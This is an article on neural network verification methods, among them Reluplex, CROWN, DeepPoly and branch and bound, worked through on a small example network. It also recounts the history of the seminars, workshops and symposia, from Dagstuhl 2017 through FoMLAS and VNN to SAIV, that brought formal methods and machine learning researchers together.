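# Workshops joining formal methods and machine learning research on neural network verification

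## Two research communities and one verification problem

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a given set, or of finding an input that violates the property. Testing is weaker because it checks only a finite sample of those inputs. Interest in verification grew during the 2010s because engineers began to consider neural networks for safety-critical work, such as steering cars and keeping aircraft apart, and because researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a network assigns to it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

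Two research communities, formal methods and machine learning, took up the problem of verifying neural networks. Formal methods researchers, who prove properties of programs and systems mathematically, publish at the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and at related conferences such as TACAS and FMCAD. Machine learning researchers, who design and train the networks, publish mainly at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Since about 2017, people from both fields have organised seminars, workshops, a symposium and a yearly competition to work on verification together.

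### The problem

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give a standard definition. Given a network that computes a function f, a bounded set C of inputs, and a property P of outputs, the verifier has to show that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. In the most studied case, C contains every input that differs from one chosen example by at most ε in each coordinate, and P requires the correct label to keep the highest score. A proof of this is a form of certified robustness, since it shows that no change within those limits alters the network's decision. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of that one example. Other properties concern whole regions of input. For instance, a collision-avoidance network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

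The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between its layers. Most of the early work treats the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through unchanged (active) and turns negative ones into zero (inactive). Fixing which ReLUs are active and which are inactive makes the whole network a linear function, and checking a linear property of it is then easy. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

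### One small network, three arguments

Consider the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the property that y is at most 1.5. A person can see that y is just the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1 and the property holds. A verifier has only the weights to work with. (Bunel and colleagues use a close relative of this network as their own toy problem, with two inputs and the signs reversed.)

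The argument that requires the least computation uses intervals. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and each ReLU returns a value in [0, 1]. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The calculation does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same x, so it includes the case where both equal 1, which no input can produce.

Linear bounds keep that dependence. If the input z of a ReLU ranges over an interval [l, u] that contains zero, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its two end points, which is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 the line is (z + 1)/2. Putting in z = x for one ReLU and z = −x for the other gives

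y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the property follows.

The remaining argument splits the problem into two cases and computes y exactly in each. When x ≥ 0, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x, which is at most 1. When x ≤ 0, the first returns zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

The linear argument happens to be exact on this network. On larger networks it usually loses precision at each ReLU whose sign is uncertain, and these losses build up from layer to layer. Splitting stays exact, but each ReLU that needs a split can double the number of cases. Much of the early literature is about how to handle either the lost precision or the growing number of cases.

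### A complete answer: Reluplex

Katz and colleagues, then all at Stanford, presented Reluplex at CAV in 2017. It follows the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) approach, in which a solver decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To verify a property, the user encodes the network together with the *negation* of the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property is proved.

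Existing solvers performed poorly on networks written this way. Katz and colleagues tried eight simple queries on two collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

Its advantage comes from delaying splits. The algorithm extends the simplex method, the classical procedure for linear constraints. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and one for its output, and their values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver repairs values that lie outside their bounds, then repairs a ReLU whose two variables do not match, and repeats. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after that ReLU has needed five repairs. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which can show that a ReLU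 is always active or always inactive, so that no split is needed. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to determine the rest.

The main test of Reluplex was a set of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which was tiny for machine learning even then. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

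In formal methods, a procedure is *sound* if its answers are always correct and *complete* if it always reaches an answer. Reluplex is both in theory, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

### Bounds cheap enough to train with: Wong and Kolter

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017, published at ICML 2018), Wong and Kolter aimed instead to train a robust network and obtain the proof of its robustness from the same calculation. Training requires computing a bound for every example repeatedly, so a solver that takes hours per query is too slow.

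Wong and Kolter start with the set of all final outputs that an attacker can reach by perturbing one input. Because this set is not convex, they enclose it in a larger convex set. To do this, they replace each uncertain ReLU with a triangle, which requires the output to be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the line u(z − l)/(u − l) from the worked example. If every point in the larger set gives the original label, no allowed perturbation of the input can change that label.

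Finding the worst point of the enclosure is a linear program, and solving one for each example and each wrong label would still take too long. So they turn to the dual problem, a related linear program in which any feasible solution, optimal or not, gives a valid bound. They show that the dual can be written as a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. A single backward pass then computes the bound, so training can optimize it directly. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they trained a convolutional network with a provable test error below 5.8% against any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1.

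A failed proof, however, leaves the question open, because the enclosure contains points that no input can produce, and one of those points may have caused the failure.

These two papers fit the usual picture of their fields, in which formal methods researchers wanted a definite answer about a given network and machine learning researchers wanted a bound they could compute thousands of times. But each side was already reading the other's work. Wong and Kolter discuss Reluplex and credit their triangle to Rüdiger Ehlers, who had used it in 2017 as one step of an exact search in Planet, a solver from the formal methods side.

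### The same line, found twice

The clearest case of parallel work came a year later. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN at NeurIPS. About two months later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. Zhang's group worked on adversarial examples and wanted to certify the largest perturbation it could. Singh's group, at ETH Zurich, came from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks whole sets of values through a program instead of the single values in an ordinary run.

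Both methods give every neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. For a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, both use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle has two lower edges, 0 and z, but both methods keep only one lower line. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping two per neuron can make the number of constraints grow exponentially as they combine from layer to layer. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Both methods set a to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

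They also use the lines in the same way. The verifier writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with the appropriate line, and continues backwards until only the network's inputs remain. In an example Singh and colleagues work by hand, this gives an upper bound of 3 for a neuron where intervals give 4. The running times match as well. Zhang and colleagues give a running time of order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Singh and colleagues give one of order n²m per neuron, which comes to the same total for all mn neurons.

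The differences lie in the details:

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Upper line, ReLU with l < 0 < u | u(z − l)/(u − l) | the same |
| Lower line, same case | z if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | z if u > −l, otherwise 0 |
| Upper line, sigmoid and tanh with l < 0 < u | through the left end of the curve and tangent to it further right; needs a binary search | through the right end, with the smaller of the two end slopes; needs no search |
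| Other functions treated | arctan | max-pooling |
| Quadratic bounds | optional | none |
| Input sets | balls in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 | boxes; also image rotations, by subdividing the range of angles |
| Floating-point rounding | not treated | bounds stay valid |

For ReLUs, then, the two rules disagree only on a tie, when u = −l. The worked example is such a tie, with both areas equal to 1, so CROWN would take the lower line z and DeepPoly would take 0. The choice does not affect the proof that y ≤ 1.5, which uses only upper lines, or the lower bound on y, since x + (−x) and 0 + 0 are both 0. It does matter for other functions, though neither line is better in general. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the line 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, while the line z gives −1. For ReLU(x) − x, the line z gives the exact minimum instead.

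Each group measured its method against Fast-Lin, an earlier machine learning method that requires the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. In February 2019, a month after DeepPoly appeared at POPL, Salman, Yang and colleagues explained how the methods are related in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Fast-Lin's parallel lines produce the shape that the program analysts called a zonotope, while CROWN and DeepPoly do not require the lines to be parallel. Later surveys treat the three methods as one family. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes them together as methods that replace two lower lines with one.

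Two teams in separate research communities derived, proved and programmed the same ReLU bound, in vocabularies different enough that a third paper had to match them up. This was wasteful, but the matching took only weeks, and groups within a single field also reach the same result at the same time. The greater loss may have been the features that only one side had. Readers who knew only one of the two methods missed either DeepPoly's protection against rounding error or CROWN's bounds for general ℓp balls.

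### Solvers as branch and bound

Salman and colleagues also found a limit to these methods. A method that relaxes each layer's activations separately cannot beat the best such relaxation, which they used more than 22 CPU-years to compute for ReLU networks. This optimum improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's bound. The smallest perturbation with which an actual attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest perturbation the optimum could certify. Weak attacks may explain some of that gap, but on networks small enough for an exact solver, much of it came from the relaxation, so better bounds of this kind would not be enough to close it.

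Bunel and colleagues had already described a way around this in their 2017 paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. They turn verification into a minimisation problem. To prove y ≤ 1.5, for example, they add a final layer that computes 1.5 − y and check whether its minimum over all inputs is negative. If it is, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds.

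Branch and bound, a standard method in optimisation, can find that minimum. The algorithm first computes a lower bound for the whole input set. If the bound is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm splits the set into parts, bounds each part, discards those whose bound is above zero and splits the rest again. If it finds an input with a negative value, it stops, because that input is a counterexample.

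All three arguments about the small network fit this scheme. With interval bounds, the lower bound on 1.5 − y is −0.5, so the algorithm has to split. Interval bounds then give 0.5 on each half, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so the algorithm discards both. With linear bounds, the first calculation gives 0.5 and no split is necessary. Better bounds reduce the number of branches but require more computation for each one.

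A branch-and-bound method needs three things: an order in which to visit the parts, a rule for splitting them, and a way to compute bounds. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet have all three, although their inventors had presented them as SMT solvers. Both split on whether a ReLU is active, but they compute bounds differently. Planet uses the full triangle, whereas Reluplex replaces the sloping upper line with the weaker condition that the output be at most u. On the small network, that condition allows y to reach 2, which is no better than the interval bound, so Reluplex cannot decide whether the property holds from its relaxation alone.

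Once the components were separate, Bunel and colleagues could swap them. They recomputed the triangles on every part, where the narrower range of inputs makes them tighter. They also tried splitting the input range instead of the ReLUs, and chose which input to split by using Wong and Kolter's fast bounds, built for training, to estimate how much each possible split would help. On the ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours, and the best of the new combinations solved 98.40% within one. It reached Reluplex's success rate about a hundred times faster. It took six times as long on each part (1.81 seconds against 0.30) but was faster overall because it visited far fewer parts.

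This is a good example of what the fields can gain from contact. Bunel and colleagues trace the earlier methods to three communities (optimisation, verification and machine learning) and ask what else in those literatures might help. Input splitting is limited, however, because an image has thousands of inputs. A follow-up paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019), returned to splitting on ReLUs, with a new rule for choosing them, and handled convolutional networks on which previous methods often failed.

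Today's leading verifiers combine both traditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces each team's description of its tool. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. It also tunes the bounds by gradient ascent, including the slope a, which CROWN and DeepPoly had set by slightly different fixed rules. PyRAT, in third place, comes from abstract interpretation and now also uses branch and bound. NeuralSAT, in fourth, keeps the architecture of an SMT solver and uses abstraction to rule out cases. The runner-up, Vibecheck, mixes techniques from nearly all of these lines. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

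### What would count as a bridge

The two fields' methods have merged, but that is little evidence that the meetings brought the communities together. CROWN, DeepPoly, the unified view and Salman and colleagues' framework all came out before VNN-COMP began in 2020, and the researchers behind them learned of work in the other field at least partly by reading it. A workshop that joined the two communities should have had other effects, and four kinds can be checked: shared participation, shared standards, joint papers and job moves.

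Shared participation means that people who have published in formal methods and people who have published in machine learning organise, speak or publish at the same meeting. Attendance figures alone cannot establish this, since everyone present may come from one field, so participants' earlier publications have to be checked. The number of people from the other field who return for later meetings is stronger evidence, because giving a single invited talk requires no further involvement.

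Shared standards are formats and rules that tools from both traditions accept. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list common tool interfaces among the competition's purposes, along with fair comparison and bringing the verification community together. The main candidates are ONNX, a file format for trained networks, and VNN-LIB, a text format for the property to be verified. Standards are the easiest of the four traces to document, but they can mislead because a competition can require entrants to use a format. Use outside the competition is better evidence that both fields have adopted it.

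A joint paper has at least one author from each field, judged by their earlier publications. To count in a workshop's favour, it also needs some link to the workshop, such as an acknowledgement or co-authors who first met there. Otherwise, workshops would get credit for collaborations that were already under way.

Researchers trained in one field sometimes take jobs in the other. These moves are rarer than papers but a stronger sign of connection between the fields, because people who change fields bring habits and contacts that a shared file format cannot transfer. The moves are also the hardest sign to trace to a cause. Machine learning has been hiring from many disciplines, and a verification researcher who joins an AI company may have moved for the salary and never attended a workshop.

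## Meetings at formal methods conferences, from the first seminars to FoMLAS

In the last week of August 2017, about 40 researchers met to discuss machine learning and formal methods at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars by invitation. Reluplex had appeared at CAV a month earlier. Two of the organisers, Susmit Jha and Sanjit Seshia, worked in formal methods, and the other two, Andreas Krause and Xiaojin Zhu, in machine learning.

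In *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*, the seminar's web page at Schloss Dagstuhl, the four explained what kept the fields apart. Each field had its own conferences and journals, and researchers seldom crossed over. They also reasoned differently. Machine learning researchers work inductively, generalising from a data set that they treat as partial, possibly noisy observations of some phenomenon. Formal methods researchers work deductively, writing a model of a system and proving what follows from it.

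The organisers expected both fields to benefit. Formal methods researchers could use learning to guide proof search or to synthesise programs from examples. Machine learning researchers could get guarantees that go beyond the usual i.i.d. assumption that future data are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. Adversarial examples break this assumption because an attacker chooses them. The organisers of another Schloss Dagstuhl seminar, on machine learning and model checking, described a similar mismatch. A model checker explores every state of a well-defined model, whereas a learning agent often has to act in an environment that nobody has modelled well.

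The 2017 organisers took care to mix participants from the two fields. They held tutorials to establish a common vocabulary, including half a day on formal methods for the machine learning researchers, and tried to include speakers from both fields in each session. At each meal, they assigned seats at random, with roughly equal numbers from each field at every table. They also arranged a joint session with a seminar on floating-point programs that was meeting there that week, and a panel discussed rounding problems in machine learning software.

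Only two of the seminar's nine session topics came close to neural network verification: adversarial analysis and repair for machine learning, and deep learning with verification and synthesis. The rest ranged from probabilistic programming to theorem proving. Schloss Dagstuhl lists 33 participants. One is Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, who later co-authored DeepPoly, but nobody on the list wrote Reluplex, Wong and Kolter's paper or Bunel and colleagues' unified view. The seminar therefore did more to connect the two fields than to connect the people then working on neural network verification.

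In the published seminar report, *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*, Seshia, Zhu and colleagues (2018) write that the meeting created new links between the communities. The web page gives two examples. One participant told the organisers that he had started a research project as a direct result, and a group planned joint workshops at venues such as CAV, PLDI, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). The organisers name neither the project nor the group, and they were reporting on their own event.

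### Thessaloniki and Oxford, 2018

The first Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) probably had a separate origin, though it would fit that plan. Its chairs, Chih-Hong Cheng of the German research institute fortiss and Indranil Saha of IIT Kanpur, are not on the Dagstuhl list. Their programme committee appears in the *Call for Papers* on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, dated 11 September 2017, only ten days after the seminar ended. The committee included Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, who had been at Dagstuhl, and Rüdiger Ehlers, whose triangle relaxation Wong and Kolter would soon use.

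Cheng and Saha motivated the workshop with self-driving cars. Since the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles, developers had turned to deep learning, which raised questions of explainability (what is happening inside the algorithm), predictability (what it will do next) and accountability (who is to blame for an accident). The workshop's goal was to discuss how formal methods could help with all three, and later organisers kept that goal almost word for word through 2023. It is narrower than Dagstuhl's aim because it covers how formal methods could help people who build learning systems, but not how machine learning might help formal methods.

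FoMLAS met on 20 April 2018 in Thessaloniki at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that includes TACAS. LiVe, a workshop on using learning in verification, met in another room the same day and had two invited talks on verifying neural networks. Guy Katz, the first author of Reluplex, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Google DeepMind gave the talks. ETAPS attendees who wanted to hear researchers from both formal methods and machine learning discuss neural network verification may have had to go to LiVe instead of FoMLAS.

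Cheng and Saha accepted only unpublished work, promised at least three referees for each paper and planned to publish the proceedings in EPTCS, an open-access series. According to ETAPS, no proceedings appeared for this workshop or for six other workshop entries that year.

Three months later, on 13 July 2018, the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC) in Oxford, which brings together CAV and other logic conferences, hosted a one-day Summit on Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods. The programme has twelve talks and a panel, on subjects including ethics, theorem proving and NVIDIA's experience with applied AI. The opening speaker described the divide as one between model-driven and data-driven computer science, and argued that the two approaches complement each other as slow and fast thinking do in people. The talk before the panel made a similar distinction between model-based and function-based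 AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM moderated the panel. The panellists were Adnan Darwiche and Stuart Russell, who both work on AI; Vasu Singh, who managed software safety at NVIDIA; and the statistician Chris Holmes.

Two of the talks presented methods for verifying networks. One covered AI2, a method from ETH Zurich that applies abstract interpretation to networks with convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The other used Lipschitz continuity. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. Given K, a verifier can run the network at a few points and bound its output everywhere in between.

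The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. Adding up the sizes of the weights gives K = 2. The network outputs 0.5 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and every allowed x lies within 0.5 of one of those points. So y ≤ 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is just enough to prove the property. More sample points would tighten the bound, and the bound is valid whenever the verifier stops.

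A third talk, on joint work with Nathan Fulton, combined the fields more directly. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The learning agent may explore only actions that a formal proof has shown to be safe, as long as a monitor finds that the world matches the model used in the proof. If the two stop matching, the agent tries to return to conditions that the model covers, at the expense of efficiency.

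Programmes like this one are good evidence of topics and, when complete, of speakers and papers. The FLoC programme has an abstract for every talk but omits most of the speakers' names. Even a complete programme does not show who attended, whether a machine learning researcher stayed after giving a talk, or what anyone learned. The Dagstuhl seating plan is better evidence of contact than any list of talks, and there is no comparable account of the later meetings.

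### VNN at Stanford, 2019

The first meeting devoted entirely to neural network verification, VNN, was one of nine small symposia in the annual spring series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held at Stanford from 25 to 27 March 2019. Although the series was an artificial intelligence event, most of VNN's organisers came from verification. Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London opened the meeting, and Katz and Vechev were also on the committee.

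The AAAI symposium's organisers described a different problem from the one raised at Dagstuhl in 2017, which was that the two fields reasoned in different ways. They wrote on the symposium's website that researchers were publishing results in several communities, including formal verification, security and privacy, systems, and AI, and said they hoped to bridge these divides. By 2019 people from each side were already working on the same problem but publishing in different places, as with CROWN and DeepPoly.

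The submission rules allowed papers already published elsewhere, which the committee reviewed only lightly, while it reviewed new work at conference standard. The proceedings were informal, so a researcher could bring a NeurIPS paper to an audience that had not read it, without giving up the original publication.

The programme of AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* contains two invited talks and 18 others, a panel of five, and a closing discussion of benchmark formats. Both invited speakers worked close to machine learning. Suman Jana of Columbia University talked about training networks that are verifiably robust, and Dvijotham about making verification tighter and faster. Six talks covered closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a machine and the network's outputs affect its next inputs, or related sequential problems. One of the six presented Verisig, whose authors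 include Rajeev Alur, a Dagstuhl participant.

A session on tools on the second afternoon included work from both traditions. It began with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, by Katz, Barrett and others. RecurJac, by Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, followed an hour later. Huan Zhang was first author on CROWN, and all three had just written a paper with Salman relating CROWN to DeepPoly.

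RecurJac bounds a network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes showing how each output changes with each input, and these bounds give better Lipschitz constants. On the small network, the slope of ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of ReLU(−x) lies between −1 and 0. Their sum lies between −1 and 1, so K = 1, half the value computed from the weights. The calculation at the two sample points then yields y ≤ 1, the true maximum.

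The symposium also had two papers meant to organise the literature, a taxonomy by Francesco Leofante and colleagues and a survey by Changliu Liu and colleagues. The survey later became a monograph, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Arnon and colleagues, in a series on optimisation.

### FoMLAS moves to CAV

FoMLAS returned on 14 July 2019, this time attached to CAV in New York and chaired by two VNN organisers, Katz and Nina Narodytska. Katz (2019) circulated the call, *CFP*, on VNN's mailing list. The chairs dropped the ban on published work and adopted rules much like VNN's. They invited original papers, extended abstracts of unfinished work, and "presentation-only papers", which the authors had recently published or submitted elsewhere. Katz explained that attendees might otherwise be unaware of important developments. All accepted papers went online as informal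 proceedings.

The topics were less open to machine learning than the rules were. They included SAT and SMT solving, integer programming, testing, statistical methods and hybrid systems, but not the training of networks that are easier to verify, which was central to Wong and Kolter's work and the subject of Jana's talk at Stanford. Although the list was not exhaustive and Jana sat on the programme committee, a machine learning researcher would have found mostly techniques from other fields. The mailing lists may have limited the audience further. *FoMLAS 2019* (2019) went out on DMANET, a list for discrete mathematics and algorithms. Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska's call for the *3rd Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2020) went out on the Types Forum, a list for programming language theorists.

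Two days after FoMLAS 2019, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, best known for work on security and machine learning, gave a keynote at CAV itself on open challenges in AI and formal verification. The talk would have reached formal methods researchers who did not attend the workshop.

CAV accepted both VNN and FoMLAS as workshops in 2020 (CAV, 2020). VNN's organisers, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu, explained that VNN concentrated on verifying neural networks, while FoMLAS covered machine learning components in autonomous systems more broadly (VNN20, 2020). *VNN20 Call for Papers and Benchmarks* (Johnson, 2020) invited benchmarks as well as new and published papers. The pandemic then moved all of CAV online. VNN's speakers recorded their talks in advance, and the live part on 21 July lasted two hours, with ten minutes of questions for each of four papers and 25 minutes for the first results of the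 competition VNN-COMP. Free registration made attending easier, but the online meeting had no equivalent of the conversations over dinner at Dagstuhl.

VNN's two keynote speakers came from different traditions. Pavithra Prabhakar of Kansas State University, who works on verifying control systems, replaced a network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals instead of numbers. The smaller network's output range contains the original's, so a proof that the smaller one is safe also holds for the original, and an integer programming solver has fewer neurons to process. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who works on adversarial machine learning, connected neural networks to a reasoning component that encodes domain knowledge and certified the robustness of the whole pipeline instead of a single network.

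VNN stopped running as a separate workshop after 2020, and FoMLAS took over part of its role. The organisers of VNN-COMP presented the competition's results at FoMLAS in July 2021, according to the Intelligent Control Lab's *2nd International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP'21)* (2021). Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska chaired FoMLAS again that year, and their *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* page links to recordings. From 2022 the workshop lasted two days.

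Every edition of FoMLAS except the first has met alongside CAV, although Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023) write in *Editor's Preface* that the workshop had done so every year since 2018.

| Edition | Host and place | Proceedings | Already published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ETAPS, Thessaloniki | none, though the chairs had planned a volume | not accepted |
| 2019 | CAV, New York | informal, online | accepted |
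| 2020 | CAV, online | informal, online | accepted |
| 2021 | CAV, online | talk recordings | no rule on record |
| 2022 | CAV, within FLoC, Haifa | Springer volume, shared with another workshop | at least one talk |
| 2023 | CAV, Paris | EasyChair volume of seven articles | no rule on record |

Formal proceedings therefore came late, starting with Isac, Ivanov and colleagues' *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. It contains eight full papers from FoMLAS 2022 and three from a workshop on numerical software verification. EasyChair, a conference software company, published the following year's volume, the 82-page *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

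Even then, most accepted papers did not appear in the proceedings. The committee accepted 17 papers in 2022, about twice as many as the Springer book contains. In 2023, according to Amir and colleagues, it accepted 14, of which six went into the proceedings along with an overview of the tutorial. Ichiro Hasuo's 2022 talk, on a logic for proving the safety of automated driving, was left out because it presented an article already in press at an IEEE journal. FoMLAS was still largely a place to present work, with publication optional.

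### What people presented in Haifa

The 2022 edition of FoMLAS, held on 31 July and 1 August, has the fullest technical record. Its programme has 19 talks: the 17 accepted papers, a session on that year's VNN-COMP and a talk on branch and bound. Katz or Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who works on programming languages and logic, was an author on nine of the 17 papers, so two research groups supplied about half of the programme.

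Matan Ostrovsky presented a paper he wrote with Barrett and Katz that is typical of the formal methods side. Existing verifiers were slow on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Their framework, CNN-Abs, removes some of a network's connections in a way that can only enlarge the set of possible outputs, then passes the simpler problem to an existing verifier. If a property holds for the enlarged set, it also holds for the real network. If the simplified problem is too coarse, CNN-Abs restores some of the connections and tries again.

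The same idea works on the small network. If the link from x to the second ReLU is cut and that ReLU can take any value from 0 to 1, the verifier finds an apparent counterexample to y ≤ 1.5. With x = 1 and the second ReLU also at 1, y is 2. But the real network gives y = 1 at x = 1, so the counterexample is false, and restoring the link removes it. Program verifiers have used this loop, called abstraction refinement, for decades. According to the abstract in FLoC's programme, CNN-Abs produced a useful but modest gain, cutting the running time of a leading verifier by 15.7% on average.

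Jianglin Lan, Yang Zheng and Lomuscio reported a much larger improvement from an optimisation technique. Their method avoids the limit that Salman and colleagues found, because it also tracks products of neuron values. The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. These conditions define y exactly, since the last one forces it to be either 0 or z. If Y stands for y², W for yz and Z for z², the last condition becomes Y = W, which is linear.

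The hard part is now to ensure that Y, W and Z really are those products. Semidefinite programming replaces this with a weaker requirement that a solver can handle efficiently, namely that the matrix

[ 1  z  y ]
[ z  Z  W ]
[ y  W  Y ]

has no negative eigenvalues. For a whole layer, the matrix also contains products of different neurons, which methods that treat each ReLU on its own leave out.

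The weaker requirement allows some false solutions. Lan and colleagues remove some of them with the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies known inequalities together. For example, when z is between −1 and 1, the upper line of the triangle gives y ≤ (z + 1)/2, so both y and (z + 1)/2 − y are at least 0. Their product is therefore also at least 0, and in the new variables it is W/2 + y/2 − Y. Because W = Y, this means Y ≤ y. The values z = y = 0.5 and Z = W = Y = 1 pass the matrix test but violate Y ≤ y, so the solver can discard them.

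Lan and colleagues apply the relaxation layer by layer and add the extra inequalities gradually to keep the computation manageable. On networks of about 1,000 neurons trained on MNIST, their method certified 70% of cases as robust, compared with 35% for the earlier method. At about 10,000 neurons, it certified 82%, while the earlier method no longer worked and certified none.

Other speakers proposed alternatives to standard verification or reported that it had failed. Natan Levy and Katz's RoMA estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification, which is closer to how regulators certify aircraft parts than proving robustness for every input. Ravi Mangal and Corina Păsăreanu proposed checking robustness while a system runs, using fast approximate checkers first and an exact one only if those cannot decide. The exact checker was rarely needed in their two case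 studies. Marco Casadio and colleagues tried to verify a natural-language classifier but could not get a positive result from the verifier, even though the data were almost linearly separable, which should have made the task easy.

The clearest contribution from the machine learning side was the talk *Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound*. The programme does not name the speaker, but it was probably Jana, who gave a talk with the same title at ICML that summer. The talk was about α,β-CROWN, which had won VNN-COMP in 2021. The tool tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, whereas earlier branch-and-bound verifiers often called a linear programming solver for each part of the search.

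The α stands for the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 has a true minimum of 0 when x is between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives a bound equal to the minimum of (α − 1/2)x, which is −|α − 1/2|. The fixed slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.5. Gradient ascent moves α towards 1/2, where the bound is 0.

The β term lets the verifier use the splits when it computes bounds. Suppose the search has fixed ReLU(x) as active, so ReLU(x) = x and x ≥ 0. Minimising x over the original range still gives −1, because the calculation ignores the condition x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx, for some β ≥ 0, never raises the value where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx is still a valid lower bound. This minimum is −|1 − β|, and choosing β = 1 raises it from −1 to the exact answer, 0. In this example the verifier could have shrunk the range of x instead.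 That is usually not possible for a ReLU deep inside a network, because the inputs that make it active do not form a simple range.

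## SAIV, a symposium with published proceedings

FoMLAS met for the last time under that name in Paris in 2023. The next summer, the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) replaced it alongside CAV in Montreal. The seven chairs of SAIV 2024 described it in their call for papers as a continuation of FoMLAS and a second workshop, WOLVERINE. Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina, who chaired the following edition, wrote in DMANET's *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025) that the two workshops had merged.

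Neither set of chairs gave a reason for the merger, but the new event's scope and proceedings suggest a possible reason. SAIV covered both "formal methods for AI" and "AI for formal methods", as the Dagstuhl organisers had wanted in 2017, whereas FoMLAS had concentrated on the first. SAIV also had its own Springer volume. The last FoMLAS proceedings contained only seven articles, so combining two small workshops may have been the easiest way to fill a volume every year.

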